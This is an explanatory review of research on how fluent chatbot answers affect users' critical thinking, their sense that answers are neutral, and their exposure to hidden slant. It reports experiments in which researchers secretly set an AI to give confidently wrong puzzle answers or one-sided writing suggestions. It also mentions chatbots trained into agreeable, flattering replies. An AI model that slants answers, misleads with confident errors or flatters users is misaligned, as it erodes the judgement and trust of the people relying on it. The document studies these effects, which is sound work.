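# How AI answers affect users' critical thinking, perceived objectivity and exposure to hidden bias

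## The three questions and the terms they need

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in finished prose, and researchers in psychology, education and political communication study how this affects readers. For example, a user asks a chatbot whether universities should require standardised admission tests. Within seconds, the chatbot produces four fluent paragraphs saying that test scores help to predict grades but also track family income, that many universities have tried doing without them, and that a test-optional policy looks fairer on balance. The user finds this sensible and moves on.

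The first question is whether users reason less with an AI answer than they would with a page of search results or a friend who disagreed. The second is whether they take the answer for a neutral summary because no columnist or campaign group signed it. The third is whether an answer that leans to one side shifts their own view in that direction. Evidence on one question settles little about the other two, though people tend to treat them as a single worry. A user can reason hard about a slanted answer and still be swayed, because they are reasoning from the facts it supplied. Another may think the chatbot is biased and still copy its conclusion to save time.

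Many people encounter AI answers. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, though that count can include the same person more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to look for information. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found in August that 77% of US adults come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

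### Critical thinking and its measures

Critical thinking means judging claims and arguments by examining evidence, assumptions and alternatives before accepting them. For admission tests, that might mean asking whether scores track income because of the test itself or because of the schooling behind it, and what universities would rely on if they dropped the scores. Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, stress that people are not born with this skill but acquire it through instruction and practice. A user who relies on AI answers may therefore skip the thinking on a given question, and may also become worse at it after a year of skipping it. A half-hour experiment can detect the skipped thinking but not the long-term decline in skill.

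Some researchers measure critical thinking with reasoning puzzles. The best known set is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, the bat costs £1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Ten pence comes to mind first, but the right answer is five. A high score is supposed to show that a person stops to check a tempting answer. It may just show that the person is good at such puzzles, because scores correlate with measures of intelligence and many people who solve the puzzles think of the right answer immediately, without having to override a wrong one.

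In an unaided test, people work with an AI for a while and then do the task without it. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images in a mock medical diagnosis with help from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. They then classified more images alone, so that the researchers could see whether they made the same errors. Removing the AI matters because a score achieved with its help measures the person and the AI together, and that score can rise even as the person does less of the work.

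Critical thinking can also be measured by self-report. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) introduced a questionnaire on how people verify and reflect on what an AI gives them. Questionnaires are cheap and can reach thousands of people, but people are not very good at judging their own competence. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which the same people had rated their own AI literacy and taken a test of it. The correlation was .055 (95% confidence interval −.047 to .156), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Self-ratings therefore accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in test scores (the correlation squared). This is some reason to doubt self-reports of critical thinking, though the exact figure deserves little weight because all three studies came from one research programme and AI literacy is related to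 critical thinking but not the same thing.

These measures can disagree because they test different things. A puzzle tests whether someone reflects on a problem with one right answer, an unaided test measures what they can do after the help is removed, and a questionnaire records what they believe about themselves. The user with the admissions question might solve the bat-and-ball puzzle but still accept the chatbot's answer without checking it, because a mistake would have no consequences. Some researchers also use a questionnaire to measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, to see whether AI affects some people more than others.

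AI use may change the kind of thinking people do as well as the amount. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with AI suggestions shifted from drawing ideas from memory to evaluating and elaborating on the suggested ones. This shift could lower scores on a test of generating ideas but might not affect scores on a test of evaluating them.

### Offloading, automation bias and trust

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task requires. Storing phone numbers in a phone is an uncontroversial example. Kelly and Burkell distinguish tools that take over a small routine part of a task, as a calculator does within a longer maths problem, from tools that take over most of it, as a navigation system does for a driver. A chatbot can do either. It works like a calculator when the user asks for the average admission test score at ten universities,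 but a user who asks whether universities should require the test at all is handing over the judgement itself.

Offloading becomes risky when the tool is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. Following bad advice is an error of commission, as when a user repeats a false statistic from an answer in an essay. Missing something the aid left out is an error of omission. For example, an answer might leave out the argument that, without test scores, admissions officers rely more on personal essays, which wealthy applicants can pay someone to polish. The user might then not think of it either. Experimenters can easily count errors of commission because they know which advice was false. Omissions are much harder to score on open questions, which have no agreed list of what a good answer must contain. That makes bias harder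 to measure, since a slanted answer can mislead mainly by leaving things out.

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Deferring to a chatbot about admission statistics, for example, is reasonable if it is nearly always right about them and the user knows little.

Researchers distinguish epistemic trust from calibration. Epistemic trust is the willingness to believe something because a given source says it. Calibration is how closely people's trust in a source matches how often it is right. Suppose a user takes ten facts from chatbot answers and feels 90% sure of each. The user is well calibrated if nine are true, but trusts too much if only six are. A user who feels only 50% sure of each when all ten are true trusts too little, and warnings about AI can have this effect.

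Calibration also applies to people's confidence in their own answers. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), a review of the literature on chatbot design, cites research in which using chatbots inflated people's confidence in their own ability without a matching gain in skill. It also describes users who catch a chatbot's mistakes in their own field but still trust it in fields where they cannot check.

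All of this requires a factual claim, and "Test scores help to predict grades" is more or less one. An experimenter couldn't mark "Universities should require tests" right or wrong, so studies of opinion have to measure changes in people's views instead of accuracy.

Perceived objectivity is the belief that a source has no side, motive or prejudice, whether or not that is true. People can trust a source's knowledge without believing it is objective, as when a client trusts a lawyer's knowledge of the law but knows whose side the lawyer is on. They may both trust a chatbot's knowledge and see it as objective if they use what psychologists call the machine heuristic, the mental shortcut "a machine produced this, so it is accurate and impartial".

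### How bias gets into an answer

"Bias" covers several faults that call for different tests. If the chatbot says a university is test-optional when it still requires the test, that is a factual error that anyone can look up. Slant is a systematic lean towards one side through the choice of facts, sources, wording or emphasis, and every sentence in a slanted answer may be true. Detecting slant requires some idea of what a balanced answer would look like, and the two sides of the admissions debate will not agree about that. The chatbot would show prejudice against a group if it advised a girl and a boy with identical records differently about whether to submit their scores. A researcher can test for this by changing only the applicant's sex.

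AI can also pass prejudice to users. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people chose traits for male and female targets, first alone and then with simulated AI input. All four groups leaned towards stereotypes at the start, and their later choices changed with the pattern of bias the researchers had built into the simulated AI. Hidden bias here means slant or prejudice in an answer that the reader does not notice, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the text alone.

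The example answer might favour test-optional admissions because of at least five influences, listed below in roughly the order they take effect.

1. Developers first train the underlying model to predict an enormous body of text. If most of what that text contains on admission tests comes from American journalism and education blogs, then the arguments common there will come most readily, and "standardised test" will tend to mean the American SAT even for a user in Leeds.
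2. Developers then fine-tune the model with human ratings. Raters compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Raters who find the fairness argument more congenial will pass on that preference without anyone intending it. Ghosh and colleagues add that this kind of training also makes chatbots agreeable, inclined to confirm what the user already thinks.
3. The developer writes instructions. Some take the form of a public document, often under the name "constitution" or "model spec", that sets out the values the developer trains the model to follow. Others sit in a system prompt, text that the model receives ahead of the user's question and that the user normally never sees. An instruction to end with a clear recommendation would be enough to turn a survey of arguments into a verdict.
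4. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Whether the top results come from a testing company or from a group that campaigns against tests can decide which studies appear in the answer. The slant may then lie in the search ranking, with the model faithfully summarising what it found.
5. Some chatbots keep a memory of the user. If the user mentioned last month that their daughter does badly in exams, the model may give more room to the case against tests. A neighbour who types the identical question may get a different answer, and neither of them will see the other's.

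The first two stages are fixed once training ends and are the same for every user of that model. Web results change from day to day, and memory differs from person to person, so a researcher who asks the question once, from a fresh account, can miss the slant that either introduces.

### What experiments, audits and surveys can establish

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets which treatment. With enough people, the groups are then alike on average in everything else, including politics and schooling, so any later difference between them comes from either the treatment or chance, and statistics can limit how much chance plausibly explains. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. The treatment groups wrote with an AI assistant, built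 on a GPT-3-generation language model, that the researchers had configured to argue one side or the other. Everyone then filled in an attitude survey, and 500 independent judges rated the opinions in the posts. Both the posts and the survey answers shifted towards the side the assistant argued. This shows that such an assistant *can* change opinions, but not how often the chatbots people really use lean that way, because the researchers chose the lean themselves.

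That requires an audit, in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to real chatbots, usually many times, and score the answers. Ghosh and colleagues cite an audit by Urman and Makhortykh in which Bard, the Google chatbot since renamed Gemini, declined to answer questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian but answered them in English. Because no ordinary users take part, such an audit can show what a chatbot produced but not whether anyone believed it. Its results also date quickly, because developers replace their models every few months.

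Surveys can show how many people use chatbots, what for, and what they think of them, but they are much less reliable for showing causes. If people who use chatbots heavily score lower on critical thinking, heavy use may have weakened their thinking, or people who dislike thinking may use chatbots more. The same problem arises with satellite navigation. Kelly and Burkell cite a systematic review in which heavier users knew their surroundings less well. The review found that the influence ran in both directions, because poor navigators relied on the device more and so got less practice.

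Hidden bias is especially hard to measure with surveys, because people cannot report an influence they did not notice. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, tested biased writing suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 participants. One of the topics was standardised testing in education, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of the bias. The researchers would have missed much of this effect if they had only asked participants whether the AI had influenced them.

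To estimate what chatbots do to public opinion, we therefore need to know how a slanted answer affects a reader, how slanted the answers people actually get are, and how many people ask. The number of people asking can be small. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8% of US adults had asked chatbots for information about the 2026 elections.

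### Reading an effect size

Experiments use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

Suppose an experimenter asks people how strongly they favour required admission tests, from 0 to 100. Those who read a neutral answer average 50, those who read a slanted one average 56, and the standard deviation is 20. Then

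d = (56 − 50) / 20 = 0.3

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.3 means that about 62% of the people who read the slanted answer score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the slant had no effect. The two groups' scores still overlap so much that you couldn't tell from one person's score which answer they had read.

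The size of d depends on the spread as well as the difference. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy. Before they interacted with any AI, their bias fell from 52.23% in the first block of trials to 49.23% in later ones, a change of three percentage points, for which the paper reports a d of 0.31. The six points in the admissions example give nearly the same d because the spread is different. The face experiment also compared the same people at two stages, and the spread used for that kind of comparison can differ from the one used for two separate groups.

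The value of d also does not show whether a result could be due to chance. The margin of error on the six-point difference is about two points either way with 750 people in each group, but about twelve or thirteen with 20 in each, so the experimenter would learn very little from the smaller study.

Whether a small d matters depends on how many people read the answer. If a public were evenly split over required tests and everyone read an answer that moved opinion by a d of 0.1, about 4 people in every 100 would change sides, enough to decide a close vote. If only 8% read it, the share Van Green found for election questions, about 3 in every 1,000 people overall would change sides.

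## Why quick, fluent answers might replace thinking and seem neutral

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied why people hand mental work to tools and why smooth prose convinces them. Their theories lead to different predictions about AI answers. For instance, if users copy an answer to save effort, paying them for correct answers should make them think more, whereas if they copy it because it reads well, they should doubt the same answer more when it is clumsily written.

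### Offloading as a choice

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, count even tilting your head to look at a rotated picture as offloading, because it saves you from rotating the picture mentally. In their account, people decide whether to offload by judging their own abilities and the tool's, and can misjudge both.

We can write the choice as a comparison. Let V be what a right answer is worth to the user, p(AI) and p(self) the user's estimates of how likely the chatbot and the user are to be right, and c(AI) and c(self) the effort of asking and of thinking. The user asks the chatbot when

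(p(AI) − p(self)) × V + (c(self) − c(AI)) > 0

Suppose a user wants to know whether test scores predict grades. They think they have an 80% chance of working out the right answer and that the chatbot has a 70% chance of giving it. Thinking takes three units of effort and asking takes half a unit, so asking saves 2.5 units. If a right answer is worth 10 units, the chatbot's lower accuracy loses the user 1 unit on average. Asking is then better by 1.5 units, so the user asks the chatbot even though they consider it less reliable than themselves. If a right answer is worth 100 units, the average loss is 10 units. Asking is then worse by 7.5 units, so the user works it out. People may therefore delegate most readily when little depends on the answer, even if they don't trust the chatbot much.

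The best evidence for this account comes from experiments on reminders, reviewed in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022). Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box on a screen, but must remember to drag a few of them to a different side. They can rely on memory or, as a reminder, move those circles next to the correct side at the start. In one version, participants earn more points for each circle they remember without a reminder. Someone who remembers 55% of the circles unaided and 100% with reminders would average 5.5 points per circle from memory if each correct one earned 10 points. To maximize their score, they should use memory if reminders earn 5 points per circle, and reminders if they earn 6. Participants generally chose reminders more often than would have maximized their score.

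Part of the reason was that participants tended to underestimate their own memory. When the researchers gave them encouraging feedback, they became more confident and relied less on reminders, though their memory had not improved. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* describes an experiment in which even people's confidence on an unrelated visual task predicted how often they set reminders. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because a group that had become overconfident still used too many reminders. Paying people for good performance reduced excess reminder use but didn't eliminate it, which Gilbert and colleagues take as evidence that people also dislike mental effort. Habit also mattered, as people who had to use reminders in the first half of one experiment tended to keep using them when they were free to stop.

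If chatbots work the same way, people who doubt themselves will ask them more often, whatever their real ability, and people who get used to asking will keep doing it. But a reminder gives people back an intention they formed themselves, and in these experiments it almost always worked. A chatbot can supply a judgement that the user never formed and that may be wrong. The reminder experiments are therefore better evidence of when people will ask a chatbot than of what they will do with its answer.

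### Why easy reading can feel like truth

Processing fluency is how easily the mind takes something in. *Processing of veracity cues* describes a 1999 experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements, some in black on a white background and some in yellow, which is harder to read. People judged the yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones more often than that, whether or not they were true. Only the colour differed, so ease of reading must have made the black statements more believable.

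Ease may also affect whether people check an answer. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* describes the proposal that how right an answer feels depends on how easily it came to mind. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the wrong answer, "ten pence", comes to mind at once and feels right, so many people don't check it. A chatbot's answer takes even less effort and could produce the same feeling, although psychologists developed this idea for answers that people think of themselves.

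There is better evidence that fluency makes people believe a statement than that removing fluency makes them reason. *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?* explains the theory that an awkward font makes a task seem hard and so prompts analytic thinking. Several early studies supported it, but others did not. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the most famous experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. People took slightly longer over problems in the awkward font but solved no more of them. Printing AI answers in such a font would therefore probably annoy readers without making them think more carefully.

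Trusting polished prose may once have been fairly sensible. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, point out that producing it used to take education and editing, so polish was an imperfect sign of competence. They draw on costly signalling theory, which holds that a signal is trustworthy only if it is too hard to fake. A chatbot lets people produce polished prose with almost no effort, so an expert's explanation and a fabrication can look the same.

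In one study, 81 people read short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing and rated each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The researchers had written some as fluent fabrications, including one about a fictional "Hua Dynasty". Without labels or other aids, participants rated the fabricated summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. One participant reported judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed".

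This experiment has two weaknesses as a test of fluency. Among the unlabelled summaries, the true one was always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha, so people may just have found quantum computing harder to believe. All the summaries were well written, so we can't tell whether readers would have caught the same fabrications in worse prose.

### Tri-System Theory

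Many psychologists divide thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, System 1 produces "ten pence" and System 2 works out that the total would then be £1.20. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) object that this picture assumes all thinking happens in the brain. They add a System 3, "artificial cognition", which runs on computers, works automatically, draws on large amounts of data and responds to what the user does.

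In their Tri-System Theory, System 3 can supply an answer before the user has an intuition. It can support deliberation, perhaps by pointing out a contradiction, and it can also replace deliberation altogether. They describe six routes from a question to a response, which might look like this for the question about admission tests:

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 answers alone | The user hated exams and says universities should drop the tests |
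| Deliberation | Doubt brings in System 2 | The user wonders what would replace the tests and compares the options |
| Offloading | System 3 helps while System 2 stays active | The user asks for studies on scores and family income, then weighs them |
| Surrender | After a brief first reaction, the user adopts System 3's answer | The user reads that test-optional policies look fairer and now holds that view |
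| Autopilot | System 3 answers with no thought from the user | The user pastes in an essay question and submits the reply unread |
| Hybrid | System 3's answer leads to more thinking, or to a change in later intuitions | The user checks the answer before adopting it, or adopts it and finds reasons afterwards |

Offloading and surrender differ in whether the user keeps deliberating. Users may critically examine a full recommendation they asked for, yet accept a single statistic without thinking. Shaw and Nave also distinguish automation bias, which they treat as a matter of particular errors, from surrender, which they see as a broader tendency to hand over judgement, effort and responsibility.

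They expect surrender to be common when people are short of time, know little about the subject, face a complex task or trust AI a lot. People who surrender should reject few answers, give short justifications and be highly confident even when they are wrong. In the researchers' experiments, people's accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, as the theory predicts.

That pattern doesn't show which route people took. A user might read the chatbot's explanation carefully, find it plausible and end up wrong, and an experimenter who sees only the final answer would count this as surrender. Short justifications are ambiguous too, since people also write little when they think a point is obvious. In a critique written with help from Claude, Shimabukuro adds that Shaw and Nave never show that their theory's predictions differ from those of automation bias. This objection is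 fair for much of the theory, because under either account we would expect people to follow confident but wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave suggest that users may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own and may not know when they have deferred to it. If delegation were only a deliberate way to save effort, people would normally remember having done it. An experimenter could test this by asking participants a week later which conclusions they had worked out themselves and comparing their replies with the chat logs.

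### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, proposed in 2008 that people judge online material partly by quick rules about its source. One of these is the machine heuristic, in which people reason, roughly, that a machine has no career to protect or party to support, so it has no motive to mislead them. People who use this rule should find the same text more impartial when it is labeled as machine-written. Under the fluency theory, the label should make no difference, because fluency depends only on the words.

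*Machine heuristic* (2024) introduced a seven-item scale that measures how strongly people hold this belief. It also identified six groups of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Fair" and "rigid" may describe the same quality, because a machine that applies one rule to everybody favours nobody and makes no exceptions.

The shortcut can therefore lower trust in a machine as well as raise it. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) studied this in content moderation, deciding which posts a platform removes, and found that people who distrust other humans tend to be more positive about machines. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) considered whether users might trust an AI fact-checker more because it is good at spotting the typical features of fake news, or less because it lacks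 the subjectivity needed to weigh evidence. Among 291 US adults, trust depended on how strongly the interface triggered the positive version of the shortcut.

Chatbot answers might trigger it because their tone is usually even and they have no visible author. A reader of a newspaper column against admission tests can find out whether the columnist works for a campaign group, but a chatbot's answer has no byline, even though developers, raters and web sources all helped to shape it.

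The user also gets only one answer, whereas a page of search results might put a testing company directly above a group that campaigns against tests, which at least shows that people disagree. Ghosh and colleagues regard the single answer as the central problem with current chatbots. They argue that when one authoritative voice gives a finished answer, the user has no perspectives to compare and little reason to look for gaps. They trace the format partly to help desks and customer-service bots. It suits questions that usually have one right answer, such as how to reset a password, much better than questions such as who should get into university.

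Other features could weaken the heuristic. Chatbots greet people, apologise and call themselves "I", so users may not think of them as machines as they do a calculator. *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025) notes that readers of news articles have preferred automated authors in some studies and human authors in others, and have made little distinction in the rest. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, suggest that people still notice whether a source is human or AI but generally no longer judge the two differently. If they are right, any impression of neutrality would have to come mainly from tone and format, and removing the AI label would do little to change it.

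### The case for deferring to AI

People constantly accept answers without checking them, and they are usually right to, though all these theories can make it sound like a failure. A patient with chest pain doesn't work through the cardiology before taking a doctor's advice, and few encyclopedia readers look up the sources. If a source is more reliable than you are on some question, you will be right more often by adopting its answer.

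Scrutiny can even reduce accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the user rejects 15 answers that look odd, of which five are wrong and ten are right. If the user corrects the five errors but replaces the ten right answers with wrong ones, they finish with 85 right answers, fewer than if they had accepted everything. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy where the system is statistically better than the person.

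People can also lose out by refusing a good tool. In one of the reminder experiments, people forgot about 45% of items when they relied on memory and only about 5% when they used reminders. Gilbert and colleagues argue that fears that tools cause mental decline, which go back at least to Socrates, are overstated because people infer long-term harm from short-term evidence. An older adult who avoids reminders to keep their memory sharp may miss more appointments without any benefit to their memory.

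Some philosophers go further and deny that using a tool means thinking less. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he and Inga each want to visit a museum, Inga remembers the address and Otto looks it up. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. On this view, a user and a chatbot may together form one larger thinker, and testing the user without the chatbot would be as unfair as taking away Otto's notebook.

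But the notebook has features that most chatbot answers lack. Otto carries it everywhere, trusts it automatically, and wrote down only what he had already accepted. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last feature was essential, but it matters here because a user who asks about admission tests for the first time has not previously accepted the chatbot's answer. The extended-mind view also doesn't imply that an extended mind thinks well. If Otto's notebook were full of wrong addresses, it could still be part of his mind, even though he would keep getting lost.

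A more practical weakness of the argument for deference is that the user must know *when* the source is reliable, because a source with a high average can still be unreliable on some topics. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example correctly answers all 80 general questions about admissions but only half of 20 questions about recent changes at local universities, for a total of 90 out of 100. A user who would be right 70% of the time on any of these questions should accept the first 80 answers and work out the other 20, for an expected total of 94. But they have to know which questions belong to which group, and they can't tell from the prose if the chatbot writes equally well about both.

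In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) describe advice from algorithms as a credence good, an economics term for something whose quality the buyer can't directly observe. Users then have to judge it by surface features such as a professional design, fluent language and a confident tone. Patients can't directly observe the quality of much medical advice either, but they can rely on exams, licences and the threat of a lawsuit. Bertina and Shakeri argue that responsibility for a chatbot's advice is spread across designers, companies, regulators and the user, so nobody is clearly answerable for it. Published accuracy tests can partly make up for this, but they usually report how a model does across many questions, not whether its answer to a particular user's question is correct.

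Deference may also weaken the skills it depends on. Kelly and Burkell observe that pupils usually learn arithmetic before they are allowed a calculator, whereas people who learn to drive with satellite navigation may never learn to find their way without it. A student who has AI write an essay mainly writes the prompt and checks the result. But checking an argument well takes practice in making and judging arguments, which the student has skipped. Each decision to defer could therefore be reasonable and still leave the student less able to tell when the next answer is wrong.

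Kelly and Burkell's argument is a prediction about learners, and it is weaker for adults who learned to reason before chatbots existed. They also concede there is little evidence that calculators damaged people's arithmetic, as many teachers in the 1970s feared they would.

### Questions with no neutral answer

People have the least reason to defer to a chatbot on questions of value, because nobody can mark its answers right or wrong and so it can't build up a record of being right. Yet people may think an impartial machine would be most useful for these questions. Shaw and Nave list the ethical reasoning of System 3 in a table as "Nonpartisan; depends on training data", and note that a well-trained system can give neutral, nonpartisan output. They don't claim that every answer is neutral, since they say elsewhere that the output reflects the gaps and biases in the system's data. But some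 questions have no neutral answer, so better training couldn't produce one.

Suppose everybody agrees on the facts about admission tests. On a scale from 0 to 10, a policy of required tests scores 8 for predicting grades and 4 for giving poorer applicants a fair chance. A test-optional policy scores 6 for prediction and 7 for fairness. If both aims matter equally, the test-optional policy wins 13 to 12. If predicting grades matters twice as much, required tests win 20 to 19. No study of admissions can show which weighting is correct, because that depends on what universities are for. A chatbot that concludes that test-optional "looks fairer on balance" has relied on a weighting that the reader doesn't see.

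Leaving out the verdict helps, but the chatbot's answer must still include some arguments and omit others. It could give each side equal space, but that seems unfair when one side is a tiny fringe. It could give each side space in proportion to public support, but then the answer depends on whether the public is American or British. It could use expert opinion instead, but then someone must decide who the experts are, and specialists in testing may disagree with sociologists who study inequality. These rules would produce different answers, and choosing between them requires a judgement about what is fair.

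An impartial tone can therefore mislead a reader even if every sentence is true. The reader sees accurate facts followed by a calm conclusion, assumes the facts led to it, and never asks how much weight each aim received. The same paragraphs in a newspaper column would probably mislead them less, because readers expect opinions from columnists and allow for them. Ghosh and colleagues warn that small choices, such as which facts to present and which assumptions to build in, can together influence the user considerably.

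Some answers are more slanted than others. Whether a particular university requires an admissions test is a matter of fact. If asked whether it should, a chatbot can explain that the answer depends on how much predicting grades matters compared with giving poorer applicants a fair chance, and show how the conclusion changes. Even this leaves things out, such as whether hard work deserves a reward, but readers can see which judgement the answer depends on and make it for themselves.

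## Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

If an AI's advice is always right, people who check it and people who copy it give the same answers, and an experimenter can't tell them apart. Researchers therefore give some people correct advice on a question and others wrong advice, and compare both groups with people who get no advice. The questions need agreed answers, so these experiments use puzzles, quizzes and medical images.

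Psychologists used this method on automated decision aids long before chatbots. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots in a flight simulator where an automated system falsely reported an engine fire. Most of the pilots shut the engine down, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simplified flight task, some with an automated monitor and some without. Students with the monitor missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with about 3% for students without one.

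Experts are less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but they still sometimes do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

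Each of those aids did one job and gave its advice as an alarm or a category. A chatbot will advise on almost anything and explain its answer in fluent prose, which might help people spot its mistakes or might make the mistakes more convincing.

### Shaw and Nave's puzzles

Shaw and Nave ran three studies with 1,372 people to test Tri-System Theory, their account of AI as a third system of thought. Participants typed in answers to seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, which has a tempting wrong answer. Those with access to AI had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short and confident explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject. In an interview for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan,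 2026), Shaw argued that the access has to be live and optional, because an experimenter who simply shows people an "AI answer" never learns whether they would have asked for it.

In Study 1, conducted in a laboratory, people without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with AI got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. The paper reports a Cohen's h of 0.81 for the difference between right and wrong advice. (Cohen's h is the counterpart of d for percentages, and 0.8 is large by convention.) The difference between wrong advice and no AI is smaller, with an h of only about 0.3.

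In Study 1, participants followed the AI on 79.8% of the puzzles where they opened the chat and it gave a wrong answer. Across all three studies, the rate was 73.2%. This lower figure includes people in Study 3 who were paid for correct answers and told after each puzzle whether they were right, and who followed wrong advice only 58% of the time. Across the three studies, people rejected the wrong answer and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

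Participants in Study 1 opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer ready. When they opened it, they adopted the wrong answer 79.8% of the time, which comes to about 42% of all the puzzles with a wrong answer ready (0.528 × 0.798). Neither the 80% nor the 73% rate is the share of people who fell for the errors, or the share of all puzzles on which people did so.

Even that overstates how often the AI misled people, because the planted error was the answer that already tempts most people. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all the puzzles. If the chat had no effect on people who left it closed, the drop among those who opened it was roughly 14.3 / 0.528, or 27 points. So out of every 100 times that someone opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they gave that answer about 80 times. They would have got the puzzle wrong on their own in about 53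 of those cases, and the AI's advice caused the error in the other 27, which is still a lot of harm from an optional chat.

Access to the AI also made people more confident. In Study 1, average confidence rose almost 12 points, from 65.3% without AI to 77.0% with it. Accuracy rose by only about 5 points, averaged over right and wrong advice. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer. Confidence still gave some indication of accuracy. In Study 3, where participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, ten more points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

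### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They expected this to increase reliance on the AI, but participants with the time limit opened the chat slightly less often than those without it (on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54%). The limit lowered accuracy on a single puzzle without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those with the limit scored 71.3% when the AI was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. With correct advice, they did much better than people working alone with unlimited time, but they had chosen to rely on the chat and may have differed from the others to begin with.

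In Study 3, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group still accepted most of the wrong advice, but they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

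We would expect this result if people copy answers partly to save effort. But the feedback also showed participants that the AI was often wrong. Because Shaw and Nave always gave the money and the feedback together, we can't tell from their study which of them caused the result.

Some participants were much more likely than others to follow wrong advice. In Study 1, each extra standard deviation of trust in AI multiplied the odds of following it by about 3.5. Participants who scored higher on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) followed it less. Across the three studies combined, participants with a higher need for cognition also followed it less. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so someone who had just relied on the AI seven times may have reported more trust for that reason.

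### The break-even point

Whether access to the AI helps on average depends on how often it is right. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the AI gives the correct answer. With the rounded figures from Study 1, people with AI do as well as people without it when

71p + 31(1 − p) = 46

This gives 40p = 15, so p = 37.5%. If the AI is right more often than that, access to it raises average accuracy on these puzzles.

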